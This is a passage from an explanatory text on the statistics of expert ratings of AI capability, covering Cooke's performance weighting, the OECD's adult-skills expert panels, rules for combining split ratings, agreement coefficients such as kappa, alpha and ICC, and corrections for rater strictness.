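Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out how the method scores departures from this pattern. With N seed questions, let s be the share of true values that fell into a range and p the share that should have. Then

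T = 2N × the sum, over the four ranges, of s × ln(s/p).

The calibration score is the estimated probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. Suppose there are 20 seed questions. The true values fall into Expert A's ranges 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, which matches the expected counts, so T is 0 and the score is 1. Expert B gives ranges that are too narrow, and the counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, so T is about 12.4 and the score is 0.006.

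Experts could do well on calibration alone by giving very wide ranges, so the method also calculates an information score, which rewards narrow ones. An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score,

or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that makes the combined panel perform best on the seed questions. If A and B are equally informative, A gets more than 160 times B's weight, even if B survives the cut-off.

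Cooke's performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens compared. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used the method's own score and the same seed questions that had determined the weights. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed later data from 530 experts. Its baseline combined only the experts' middle estimates, with equal weights. Most of the improvement over this baseline came from asking experts how uncertain they were. Using their full distributions with equal weights gave a 46% improvement, and performance weights raised it to 65%.

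It is also hard to find enough good seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an objection by Bolger and Rowe that ten are too few to tell whether experts are calibrated. Bolger and Rowe estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

Related seed questions make this worse. If five of them concern benchmark scores of the same new model, and that model is unexpectedly strong, an expert can miss all five for the same reason, yet the method counts five separate errors. In Calleo's simulations, the usual calculation rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts at a threshold that should reject 5%. In three real studies, he estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

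The method is most useful when some raters are unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied it to panels of language models and found that simple averages and majority votes did well when every model was strong but became fragile when some were unreliable.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows the true level of a broad capability such as AI's creativity, so it can't serve as a seed question. Benchmark scores could serve instead, but an expert who predicts them well may still be a poor judge of creativity. Experts may also resent being graded. These problems make performance weights hard to justify for ratings like the OECD's.

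### The OECD's adult-skills studies

The OECD mostly used a modified Delphi method. Its longest-running test of expert judgement drew on the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which measures reading and everyday mathematics among people aged 16 to 65. The experts judged whether AI could answer each of 57 literacy questions and 56 numeracy questions, rather than placing AI on a scale of capability levels.

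The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) compares three rounds of expert ratings. In 2016, 11 computer scientists gave their ratings at a two-day meeting. In 2021, a panel of 11, including six from the 2016 panel, rated the questions in an online survey. In September 2022, four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI rated the numeracy questions again.

The 2021 panel received the questions a week before the survey opened and had two weeks to complete it. Each expert then received a handout showing their own ratings beside the group's averages. The panel met online for four hours to discuss the questions it disagreed on most, and the OECD invited all 11 experts to revise their ratings, but none did.

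Baret and colleagues report that experts often explained in the meeting how they would change their judgement but did not go back to the survey to do it. The final ratings therefore left out much of what the discussion had achieved. In the reef study, by contrast, participants had only 21 questions, and the second round was a scheduled step with a blank form to fill in. A panel facing 113 questions would probably revise more if the organisers asked it to re-rate just the disputed ones before the meeting ended.

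For literacy, the study still produced a plausible result. The share of questions that most experts thought AI could answer rose from 55% in 2016 to 80% in 2021. On the hardest questions, it rose from 20% to 70%. This fits the arrival of large language models. The change of panel does not explain the rise, because among the six experts who took part both times, the share rose even more, from 48% to 85%.

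The share for numeracy fell by 14 percentage points, to 66%, when the OECD combined the ratings of the 11 experts from 2021 with those of the four specialists. In the discussion, experts suggested that AI's ability in mathematics had probably changed little.

The six returning experts, however, rated AI higher as a group in 2021 than in 2016 at every level of difficulty, and four of them raised their individual averages. Jerry Hobbs gave high ratings both times, but Vasile Rus, of the University of Memphis, went from 70% to 2%. Rus explained that in 2021 he had imagined a much more general system.

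The choice of experts also distorted a forecast. In 2016, the three panel members who were most sceptical about AI's numeracy predicted that it would solve 40% of the hardest numeracy questions by 2026. The full panel thought AI could already solve more than that in 2016. Anyone who compared the two figures would have concluded that experts expected AI to get worse.

### Many narrow systems or one general system

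The 2021 panel split into two groups on numeracy. Four experts were optimistic about most of the questions. The OECD counts four pessimists, while Staneva counts five experts who rated AI poorly on almost every question.

In one disputed question, test-takers had to use a salesperson's travel log to work out her reimbursement for her last trip, by multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a daily allowance. Optimists argued that a system could solve it if developers trained it on enough similar tables. Pessimists accepted this but doubted the same system could also handle the test's maps, graphs and images. The instructions were to imagine one system for the whole numeracy test, but not everyone followed them.

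Experts who imagined a single system had different designs in mind. One optimist proposed a set of specialised programs, with another program to recognise each type of question and send it to the right specialised program. Some experts who gave lower ratings were thinking of a single model trained on text and images together, an approach still at an early stage. The set of specialised programs would pass the test but might fail if a question changed slightly, so it is questionable whether passing would show numeracy.

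Staneva averages each expert's ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 and measures disagreement by the standard deviation of these averages. For numeracy, it was 22.3 in 2016, 35.1 in 2021 and 24.0 among the four specialists in 2022. If the averages of 11 experts were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the standard deviation would be about 33, so the 2021 panel was more divided than that. For literacy and for a separate set of school-science questions, the standard deviation was never above 17.3.

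The OECD gave the four specialists clearer instructions. They received a description of the skills that the test measures and nine example questions, and had to describe the system they were imagining before rating it. This settled what kind of system they were judging, but their ratings still differed because they used different time frames. Three expected that a development effort starting then would succeed within a year, and gave middling or high ratings. The fourth gave low ratings because existing systems could not yet pass, although he agreed that they probably would within a year.

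The lower standard deviation in 2022 is weak evidence that the new instructions worked, because the panel had only four members, all specialists, and the field had advanced since the first round.

The OECD concludes that the experts agreed in substance even though their ratings differed. Both camps in 2021 thought that narrow systems could solve the questions and that AI with general mathematical ability was not yet possible. This convincingly explains much of the split, but the 11 experts never re-rated the questions under a shared definition, so we don't know how much disagreement would have remained.

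### What the answers meant

In 2016, the experts could answer "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". Some used "Maybe" when they did not know whether AI could answer a question, and others used it as a hesitant "Yes". Leaving these answers out therefore discards some hesitant "Yes" answers, but counting each as half a "Yes" treats experts who did not know as if they partly agreed.

In the 2021 survey, the OECD asked "How confident are you that AI technology can carry out this task?" Experts picked a percentage in steps of 25 points, where 0% was a firm no, 50% meant "Maybe" and 100% was a firm yes, or they could say that they didn't know.

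This scale lets experts express doubt, but it combines their confidence with their view of what AI can do. An expert who has tested a system and knows that it gets such questions right half the time might choose 50%, but so might one who has never seen a system attempt them and doesn't know how it would do. Baret and colleagues report that computer scientists and survey specialists had endorsed the combined scale at a planning meeting. It would have been better to ask experts separately how well AI can answer the questions and how sure they are.

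How analysts counted "Maybe" affected the results. In the OECD's 2021–22 figures, AI scored 66% in numeracy when analysts left "Maybe" out and treated every other answer as a plain "Yes" or "No", and 73% when they weighted answers by confidence and counted "Maybe" as half a "Yes". In literacy, where experts agreed more, the same change raised the score only from 80% to 83%.

The instructions also told experts to assume that a team would spend up to a year and USD 1 million adapting existing techniques to the test. This was reasonable because no one had built a system for PIAAC, and the lack of one did not show that AI was incapable of the test. But it meant that experts had to forecast the result of an engineering project instead of rating current ability. Some optimists said that more than USD 10 million would be enough to master the literacy test, while pessimists thought money was not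 the obstacle. On the experts' advice, the OECD later replaced the fixed sum with the budget of a major commercial project. Its 2022 study of occupational tasks allowed any amount of development that relied on established techniques.

Each of these changes makes sense on its own, but they make ratings harder to compare over time. A rating may be higher under the larger hypothetical budget because AI has improved or only because the budget has grown.

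A test question can also measure a skill other than the one it is meant to test. One numeracy question, which most adults found easy, asked people to count the bottles in a picture. In 2016 the experts gave AI their lowest rating on this question because packaging hid parts of the bottles, so AI's difficulty was in seeing the bottles rather than counting them. In 2021 the OECD therefore asked experts which parts of a task AI could do, but few answered and it stopped asking.

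Many of these problems would disappear if raters had to name an existing system and say what it can do without further development. Rating what developers could build within a year would then be a separate task. However, ratings of existing systems would miss abilities that would be easy to develop but that no company has had a reason to pursue.

### Recruiting a larger panel

A panel of 11 may not represent its field, so the OECD tried to recruit a much larger one for the school-science questions. Baret and colleagues report that the team contacted 189 people, of whom 63 expressed interest and 33 completed the survey.

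| | Contacted | Interested | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts recommended by existing panel members | 119 | 34 | 13 |
| Experts found by the OECD team | 51 | 10 | 5 |
| Graduate students | 19 | 19 | 15 |
| Total | 189 | 63 | 33 |

Recruitment was harder than it looks from the totals. The OECD reached the students through a form and seems to have counted only those who responded. Of the 170 experienced experts, 18 finished, about one in nine. Nearly half of the final panel were students.

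The team randomly assigned the 44 interested experts to four groups of 11, offering one group EUR 800, another co-authorship of a future report, the third both, and the last neither. The group offered both had the highest completion rate. More than half of those offered only money completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship. The group with no incentive also had a low completion rate. The team offered all the students EUR 250, so it couldn't measure what difference the money made to them.

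The groups were too small for the exact rates to be reliable, but payment worked much better than the offer of co-authorship. However, those who completed the survey most often cited interest in the assessment and its questions as their reason, and they cited co-authorship least often. Perhaps people were willing to consider a long survey because it interested them, and finished it because they were paid.

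The OECD decided that small panels were good enough because the larger panel's ratings resembled those of 12 familiar experts. That is reasonable given the cost, but the comparison was not very independent. Members of the existing panel had recommended 13 of the 18 experienced experts who finished, and they may tend to recommend people who think as they do.

### When the panel is split

How an analyst combines the answers matters most when experts disagree. Suppose seven experts rate AI on a five-level scale. Three choose level 2 because they are thinking of general systems, and four choose level 4 because they are thinking of narrow ones. If one of the four switches to level 2, the median falls from 4 to 2, while the mean falls only from about 3.1 to 2.9.

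| Rule | Levels 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 | Levels 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 4 | 2 |
| Median | 4 | 2 |
| Mean | 3.14 | 2.86 |
| Highest level that at least two-thirds consider reached | 2 | 2 |

The majority and the median fall by two levels because one expert changed their mind. The mean is more stable, but here too it lands near a level that none of the experts chose. The two-thirds rule gives level 2 in both cases, which would suit a buyer who wants to avoid overrating AI, but in the first case it ignores the view of four of the seven experts.

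A majority rule can exaggerate a split even more when it applies to a whole test. Suppose eight of 15 experts think AI can answer every question and seven think it can answer none. Under the majority rule, AI scores 100%. If one of the eight switches to the other view, the score falls to zero, although the average rating only moves from 53% to 47%.

The numeracy ratings showed a similar but less extreme effect. One vote often decided whether a question counted as solvable. The original 2016 study averaged the experts' ratings, but the OECD recalculated its results by majority to compare them with those from 2021. With averages, the numeracy ratings still declined, but by less on the harder questions.

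Leaving out disputed questions creates a different problem, because the score then covers fewer questions and can rise without the experts becoming more optimistic. When the OECD required a two-thirds majority, only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions remained. On the hardest literacy questions, the same requirement raised AI's score from 70% to 86% by removing three of the ten questions that had a simple majority.

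Averages can also fail when experts estimate quantities with no upper limit. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) finds that experts' errors can be so extreme that adding more forecasts may not stabilize the average. A five-level scale limits the size of these errors because no rating can be off by more than four levels.

If experts on a panel are answering different questions, no formula for combining their ratings can correct for that. Baret and colleagues allow for two or three estimates when experts belong to distinct schools of thought. For numeracy in 2021, the OECD could have asked every expert to rate both a collection of narrow systems and a single general system, then published a separate estimate for each.

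## How is agreement between raters measured, and how much is there?

The simplest way to measure agreement is to count how many raters gave the same answer. But raters can match by chance, and a count treats ratings of 2 and 3 as no closer than ratings of 1 and 5. Some statistical coefficients deal with both problems, though they can give very different figures for the same ratings.

### Majorities and luck

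The OECD measured agreement by counting matching answers in its first study of occupational tasks. In July 2022 it asked 12 computer scientists how confident they were that AI could carry out 13 tasks, such as giving a manicure, from tests that certify workers. They answered on the same 0% to 100% scale as in the 2021 adult-skills survey. Kalamova counts 0% and 25% as "No" and 75% and 100% as "Yes", and treats seven matching answers as a consensus. By that rule, the experts agreed that AI could do four of the tasks and could not do five, and they reached no consensus on the other four.

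Majorities on nine of the 13 tasks are only modest evidence of agreement, because seven of 12 experts can easily match by chance. If every expert had tossed a coin between "Yes" and "No", at least seven would have matched on about ten tasks. The experts could also answer "Maybe", which makes a chance majority less likely, but picking one of the five percentages at random would still have produced a majority on about four tasks. The average confidence for each task is better evidence of agreement. It ranged from 10% to 92%, whereas random answers would have put nearly every average between 30% and 70%.

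The experts also differed in their general optimism. Averaged over all the tasks, José Hernández-Orallo's confidence was 30% and Guillaume Avrin's was 73%, while the other ten experts were between 40% and 60%. The four specialists in robotics, including Avrin, were more confident on average than the other eight. They were especially confident about the physical work in metalworking and product design, but both groups doubted that robots could manage nursing or perming hair. Perhaps the specialists knew of machines that the others did not, but Kalamova cautions that roboticists may simply be more optimistic, or that the gap may be a coincidence in such a small group. The experts also made different assumptions about whether the machine was general-purpose or built for the job, so some of the disagreement probably came from the questions.

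### Kappa and alpha

Suppose three raters place five systems on a five-level scale.

| System | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| S | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| T | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

No system gets the same level from all three raters, so a count of unanimous ratings would be zero. But Raters 1 and 3 rank the systems identically, and Rater 2 differs from Rater 1 only on system R.

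Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Chance agreement is how often they would match if each used every level as often as before but assigned the levels to systems at random. Raters 1 and 3 would match 20% of the time by chance but never do, so their kappa is (0 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = −0.25, which, taken at face value, means they agree less often than they would by chance.

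Weighted kappa also takes account of how far apart the ratings are:

weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of w_ij × p_ij) / (sum of w_ij × p_i × q_j).

Here p_ij is the share of systems that one rater puts at level i and the other at level j, while p_i and q_j are the shares that each rater puts at those levels overall. The weight w_ij is the penalty when one rater chooses i and the other chooses j. Linear weights equal the distance between the two levels, |i − j|, and quadratic weights equal its square. Raters 1 and 3 are always one level apart, so their average penalty is 1 with either weighting. With quadratic weights, pairing their ratings at random would give an average penalty of 3.08, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.08 = 0.68. With linear weights, kappa is 0.29.

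Analysts can therefore make the same two raters appear to agree much more or less by changing the weights. de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, note that some statisticians advise against weighted kappa for this reason. In one of their examples, two observers rated a teacher on 35 items, and kappa was 0.61 without weights, 0.68 with linear weights and 0.77 with quadratic weights. Both of these common sets of weights also assume that the levels are equally spaced. Kendall's tau, an alternative, is a rank correlation that uses only the order of the levels. It is a perfect 1 for Raters 1 and 3, but it would also be 1 if Rater 3 were two levels more generous, so it can't show whether raters agree on the level itself.

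Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and does not require everyone to rate everything, which makes it convenient for a panel whose members skip questions outside their field. It is defined as

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

Observed disagreement is the average squared distance between two ratings of the same target. Expected disagreement is the average squared distance between any two ratings in the whole data set. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that ratings of the same target are no closer than ratings picked at random.

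For ordinal data, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines the distance between two levels as the number of ratings at the levels between them plus half the ratings at the two levels themselves. The table has two ratings at level 1, four at level 2 and four at level 3, so the distance from level 1 to level 3 is 1 + 4 + 2 = 7. The distance doesn't depend on the levels' numbers, so renumbering them in order would leave alpha unchanged. But a step between two frequently used levels counts for more than a step between two rarely used ones, so the same one-level disagreement may weigh more in one study than in another. For the five systems, alpha is 0.66.

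### Agreeing on the order and agreeing on the level

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between targets. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* gives the usual model for a panel in which everyone rates every target, as that article sets out:

rating = overall mean + target effect + rater effect + residual.

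The target effect is how much better or worse than average a system is. The rater effect is how lenient or severe a rater is compared with the others. The residual is whatever remains, such as Rater 2's unusually low opinion of system R.

To estimate the three variances, an analyst first calculates a "mean square" for each source. For systems, this is the sum of the squared differences between each system's average and the overall average, multiplied by the number of raters and divided by the number of systems minus one. The calculation for raters swaps the two roles. In the example, the mean squares are 3.767 for systems, 2.067 for raters and 0.067 for the residual. The variances are then

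- systems: (3.767 − 0.067) / 3 = 1.233
- raters: (2.067 − 0.067) / 5 = 0.400
- residual: 0.067.

The ICC for consistency ignores the rater variance, because leniency towards every system does not change their order. The ICC for absolute agreement includes it:

consistency = 1.233 / (1.233 + 0.067) = 0.95

absolute agreement = 1.233 / (1.233 + 0.400 + 0.067) = 0.73.

Rater 3's leniency explains the gap. If Rater 3 had rated every system one level lower, their ratings would have matched Rater 1's exactly, and both coefficients would have been 0.95.

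The right coefficient depends on how people will use the ratings. A buyer who wants the best of the five systems can rely on consistency, since all three raters put T first. A regulator who wants to know which systems have reached level 4 needs absolute agreement, because Raters 1 and 2 would name only T, while Rater 3 would name R, S and T.

A paper that reports "the ICC" without saying which form it used can mislead. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* reproduces a list of ten forms, which differ in whether they measure consistency or absolute agreement and whether they describe one rater or an average of several, among other things. In the common notation, for a single rater, ICC(3,1) measures consistency and ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement.

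All of them treat the levels as equally spaced. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, this is usually defensible when a scale has at least five roughly evenly spaced levels. The OECD's scales have five levels, but nobody knows whether they are evenly spaced.

| Coefficient | When it fits | Five-system example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | Two raters who rated the same targets | 0.68 for Raters 1 and 3, with quadratic weights |
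| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | Any number of raters, with or without gaps in the data | 0.66 |
| ICC, consistency | The order of the targets matters and equal steps are a tolerable assumption | 0.95 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | The levels themselves matter and equal steps are a tolerable assumption | 0.73 |

The ICC also depends on which targets the raters assess. If we drop the weakest and strongest systems and keep only Q, R and S, the consistency ICC falls from 0.95 to 0.67 and the ICC for absolute agreement from 0.73 to 0.29. The ratings are unchanged, but the remaining systems are more alike, so differences between raters make up more of the variance. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* relays advice to use a varied sample of at least 30 observations and three raters. By that standard, an ICC from five systems would be a rough estimate,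 as would one from the bank's ten platforms if the bank had kept the individual marks.

### When the only target is current AI

The OECD's capability ratings describe the state of the art, so each scale has only one target. The usual ICC cannot be calculated with one target, because there are no differences between targets to measure and the mean square for targets would require dividing by zero.

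Krippendorff's alpha doesn't help either. When every rating belongs to the same target, observed and expected disagreement are equal, so alpha is 0 whether the experts are one level apart or four. If the experts are unanimous, both are zero and alpha is undefined. An analyst who didn't notice this could report an alpha of 0 as proof that a nearly unanimous panel disagreed.

We can still describe how spread out the ratings are. Suppose five experts rate AI's creativity on a five-level scale and choose levels 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Three chose level 3, nobody was more than one level away from it, and the average distance from the median was 0.4 levels. To judge whether 0.4 is small, we could compare it with random ratings. Ratings chosen at random from all five levels would be 1.2 levels from level 3 on average. But perhaps no serious expert would choose level 1 or 5, in which case the random ratings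 should come from levels 2 to 4, and the average distance would be only 0.67 levels. Because the comparison depends so much on this assumption, it is safer to publish how many experts chose each level.

Another solution is to use more targets. In the 2022 study, the 13 tasks could serve as targets, and an ICC across them would measure how much experts agreed about which tasks were harder for AI. A panel could also rate several named systems, but these should be close enough in ability that experts might reasonably disagree about them. Adding a much weaker chatbot from 2010 would raise the ICC because everyone would rate it lowest, but it wouldn't make the ratings of current AI more reliable.

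### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) had enough targets to measure reliability properly. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented messages from people with mental health problems. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote 90 answers each. The psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using written descriptors and without knowing which model wrote it. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and comparing practice ratings.

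Despite this preparation, no factor had a single-rater ICC above 0.30. The study uses the ICC for absolute agreement and follows a convention in which values below 0.40 are poor. It also cites 0.67 as the minimum for Krippendorff's alpha.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
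| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

The pooled ICC of 0.269 means that only about 27% of the variance in scores came from differences between the answers. Even so, the psychiatrists' average deviation was only 0.46 to 0.60 points, depending on the kind of risk in the message. If the four models' answers were mostly similar in quality, that would also have lowered the ICC, as it did for systems Q, R and S. Either way, one psychiatrist's score is a poor way to tell these answers apart, and developers need to tell them apart if they want to train a model on the scores.

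Much of the disagreement was systematic. The most lenient psychiatrist scored higher than the strictest in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. Their average scores on boundaries were 3.8 and 2.1, respectively. In interviews, the strictest psychiatrist said they gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The most lenient was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The third cared most about whether an answer would encourage the user to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat.

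This is a worse problem than Rater 3's leniency in the five-system example. Rater 3 used four levels and could still tell good systems from bad ones, but the strictest psychiatrist gave nearly every answer a 2 on boundaries. Correcting for severity by adding a point or two to all those scores would bring the averages closer, but it would reveal almost nothing about which answers were better, because the scores barely vary.

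The negative alpha for boundaries has a similar explanation. Alpha can be negative when one rater consistently scores higher than another. If one rater gives ten answers a 4 and another gives all ten a 2, alpha is −0.9, because two ratings of the same answer always differ, while two ratings picked at random from the whole set often match. Jafari and colleagues interpret their negative alpha as a sign that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low, but in this example alpha is negative even though neither rater ranks any answer above another.

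The study also found that raters disagreed more where mistakes would be most dangerous. The average deviation was 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The difference is small, but the study's tests suggest it is not due to chance.

The paper makes a good case that the psychiatrists held different standards, but part of its evidence is confusing. It argues that the strictest psychiatrist had a coherent outlook because that person also gave the highest scores for potential harm. Yet it describes 5 as the best score on every factor, which would mean that this psychiatrist considered the answers the least harmful. The interviews are more convincing. The researchers chose the three psychiatrists for their different specialties and theoretical orientations, so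 the study can show that such differences exist within the profession, but not how common each view is.

### How many raters are enough?

If raters' errors are independent, some of them cancel out when we average the ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters, where r is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.269 and three raters, the formula gives 0.525, which matches the pooled figure for the psychiatrists. To find how many raters a study needs, we can rearrange it:

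k = target × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − target)).

For a single-rater ICC of 0.27 and a target of 0.80, this gives 0.80 × 0.73 / (0.27 × 0.20) = 10.8, which rounds up to 11 raters. A target of 0.90 would require 25. For boundaries alone, where the ICC was 0.087, reaching 0.80 would require 42 psychiatrists. Eleven psychiatrists would need to give 31,680 scores to cover the same answers and factors, compared with 8,640 in the actual study.

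The average of many ratings can be reliable even when the raters agree poorly. With a single-rater ICC of 0.27, the average of 50 raters would have a reliability of about 0.95, but any two raters would still agree poorly. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, criticise psychologists for overlooking this. Studies of first impressions often report Cronbach's alpha, the consistency ICC for an average, as if it measured agreement between people, but alpha rises with the number of raters even when their agreement stays the same.

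Raters are only one source of error. A chatbot's empathy score also depends on which prompts it receives, because it may respond well to grief but badly to anger. Generalizability theory extends the ICC to several sources of error at once. A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates how much variance comes from systems, prompts, raters and their combinations. A decision study, or D-study, uses these estimates to work out how many prompts and raters a future evaluation needs.

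For systems that all receive the same prompts and have the same raters, the Stanford AIMS Lab gives the generalizability coefficient as

G = V_s / (V_s + V_sp / n_p + V_sr / n_r + V_res / (n_p × n_r)).

V_s is the variance between systems. V_sp measures how much systems differ in which prompts they handle well, and V_sr measures how much raters differ in which systems they favour. V_res is the residual, and n_p and n_r are the numbers of prompts and raters.

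Suppose a pilot study finds that V_s is 1, V_sp is 2, V_sr is 0.2 and V_res is 1, and the budget covers 40 ratings per system.

| Design | Error variance | G |
|---|---|---|
| 4 prompts, 10 raters | 0.545 | 0.65 |
| 20 prompts, 2 raters | 0.225 | 0.82 |
| 40 prompts, 1 rater | 0.275 | 0.78 |

Hiring ten raters is a poor use of money here because the main problem is the choice of prompts. Using only one rater is also a mistake, since that person's preferences for particular systems never average out. If V_sr were much larger, it would be better to hire more raters and use fewer prompts.

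*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied this approach to essay scoring. When two raters each scored two writing tasks per student, the coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. Adding more tasks improved both results. For AI evaluations, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study that varies the factors that will vary in real use, so that researchers can identify the sources of error before they pay for a larger study.

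Like the consistency ICC, G ignores overall differences in severity between raters. When the level of the scores matters, researchers use the index of dependability (Φ). *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) reports both G and Φ for automated essay scoring. In the five-system example, averaging all three raters gives a G of 0.98 but a Φ of 0.89, because Rater 3's leniency still affects the average.

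### When more raters do not help

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters are trying to measure the same thing and make independent errors. If they hold different definitions, adding more raters gives a more precise average that doesn't correspond to any one definition. For example, if half of 100 experts rate general systems at level 2 and the other half rate narrow systems at level 4, the average is 3, with a standard error of only 0.1. But if three-quarters of the panel favoured the narrow definition, the average would be 3.5. The result therefore depends on whom the organisers invited, as it partly did when the OECD's numeracy panel split over the same question.

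Shared errors are harder to notice because they look like agreement. An average rating can be written as

average rating = true level + shared error + average of the individual errors.

Only the last term shrinks as the panel grows. A shared error can even increase the ICC. If every rater mistakes good prose for social understanding, the ICC will count differences in the chatbots' prose as real differences in social ability. No reliability coefficient can reveal this, so researchers need outside evidence, such as the chatbots' scores on a test that doesn't reward style.

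Different definitions are easier to detect, for example by having people rate the same targets twice. Someone who gives a chatbot a 2 in March and a 4 in April is unreliable, so others can't be expected to agree with them consistently. But if one rater gives it a 2 both times and a colleague gives it a 4 both times, they probably have different standards. Kramer and colleagues used this method with students who rated photographs of faces, and found that personal and shared standards explained similar amounts of the variation in ratings of trustworthiness and dominance. The psychiatrists rated each answer only once, so Jafari and colleagues had to use interviews and patterns in the scores to distinguish different standards from carelessness.

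Sometimes one person can defend more than one rating of the same thing. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task indeterminate when items may have several correct ratings, because the criteria are ambiguous or because raters disagree on principle. Most surveys make people choose one answer anyway. Suppose five of ten experts rate a system at level 3 and the other five at level 4. There may be two camps that each consider the other wrong, or all ten may think both levels are reasonable and have picked one arbitrarily. The survey results would be identical, and Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, no analysis of such forced choices can tell the two cases apart.

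They suggest asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. On a capability scale, experts could tick both level 3 and level 4, or only one. If most ticked both, the designers would know that the descriptors don't separate the two levels clearly. If some ticked only level 3 and others only level 4, the designers could ask what each group was looking for and have those things rated separately.

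The boundaries factor in the psychiatrists' study is a good candidate for this treatment. An AI disclaimer and a suggestion to seek professional help are both easy to find in a text, so raters would probably agree about whether each was present. They could still disagree about how much each matters, but developers would know which one a chatbot had left out.

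## How can differences in strictness between raters be corrected?

An analyst can estimate how strict each rater is by comparing ratings of the same targets, then estimate what a rater of average strictness would have given each target. This stops a system from losing marks only because it got a strict rater. It doesn't show whether the strict or lenient raters had the better standard.

Severity is a rater's stable tendency to rate lower than others, and leniency is the opposite. Central tendency is the overuse of the middle levels, which makes good and bad systems look more alike than they are. Raters can also differ at a single threshold, the boundary between two adjacent levels. For example, two experts might agree on what deserves level 2 or 3, but one might require far more than the other for level 4.

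Even professional raters can differ greatly in strictness. In *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, Eckes found that raters for a test of German as a foreign language differed strongly in strictness, although their ratings were fairly consistent overall. Testing companies train large pools of raters to limit the problem. AI developers often rely on smaller, temporary groups, and in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) warn that a few unusual raters in such a group can distort the results.

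If every rater rates every target, differences in strictness don't change how the targets' averages compare. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored 148 submissions from teams working on a creative task. The strictest rater's average was 3.05 and the most lenient rater's was 5.36. Correcting for this made no difference to the teams' scores, because the same four raters had scored every team. Correction matters when raters see different targets, which happens when nobody has time to rate everything or when a panel gains new members between rounds.

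### How a rater model works

The simplest correction is to subtract each rater's average from their ratings. But this treats the steps between levels as equal. It also goes wrong at the ends of the scale, because a strict rater who already puts a mediocre system at level 1 can't go any lower for a bad one. An ordinal rater model handles both problems. It places each target's capability on a continuous line, uses thresholds to divide the line into levels, and adds a term for severity:

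log-odds of level k or higher = capability − threshold for level k − rater's severity.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. To turn them back into a probability,

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

Suppose a system has a capability of 0.5 and the threshold for level 3 is 0. For a neutral rater, whose severity is 0, the log-odds of rating the system at level 3 or higher are 0.5, which is a probability of 0.62. For a stricter rater, whose severity is 1, the log-odds are −0.5 and the probability is 0.38.

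We need all the thresholds to get the probability of each level. Let the thresholds for levels 2 to 5 be −2, 0, 1.5 and 3. The table adds a third rater with central tendency, whose thresholds of −4, −1, 2.5 and 5 have the same average but are further apart.

| Rater | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8% | 30% | 35% | 19% | 8% |
| Severity of 1 | 18% | 44% | 26% | 9% | 3% |
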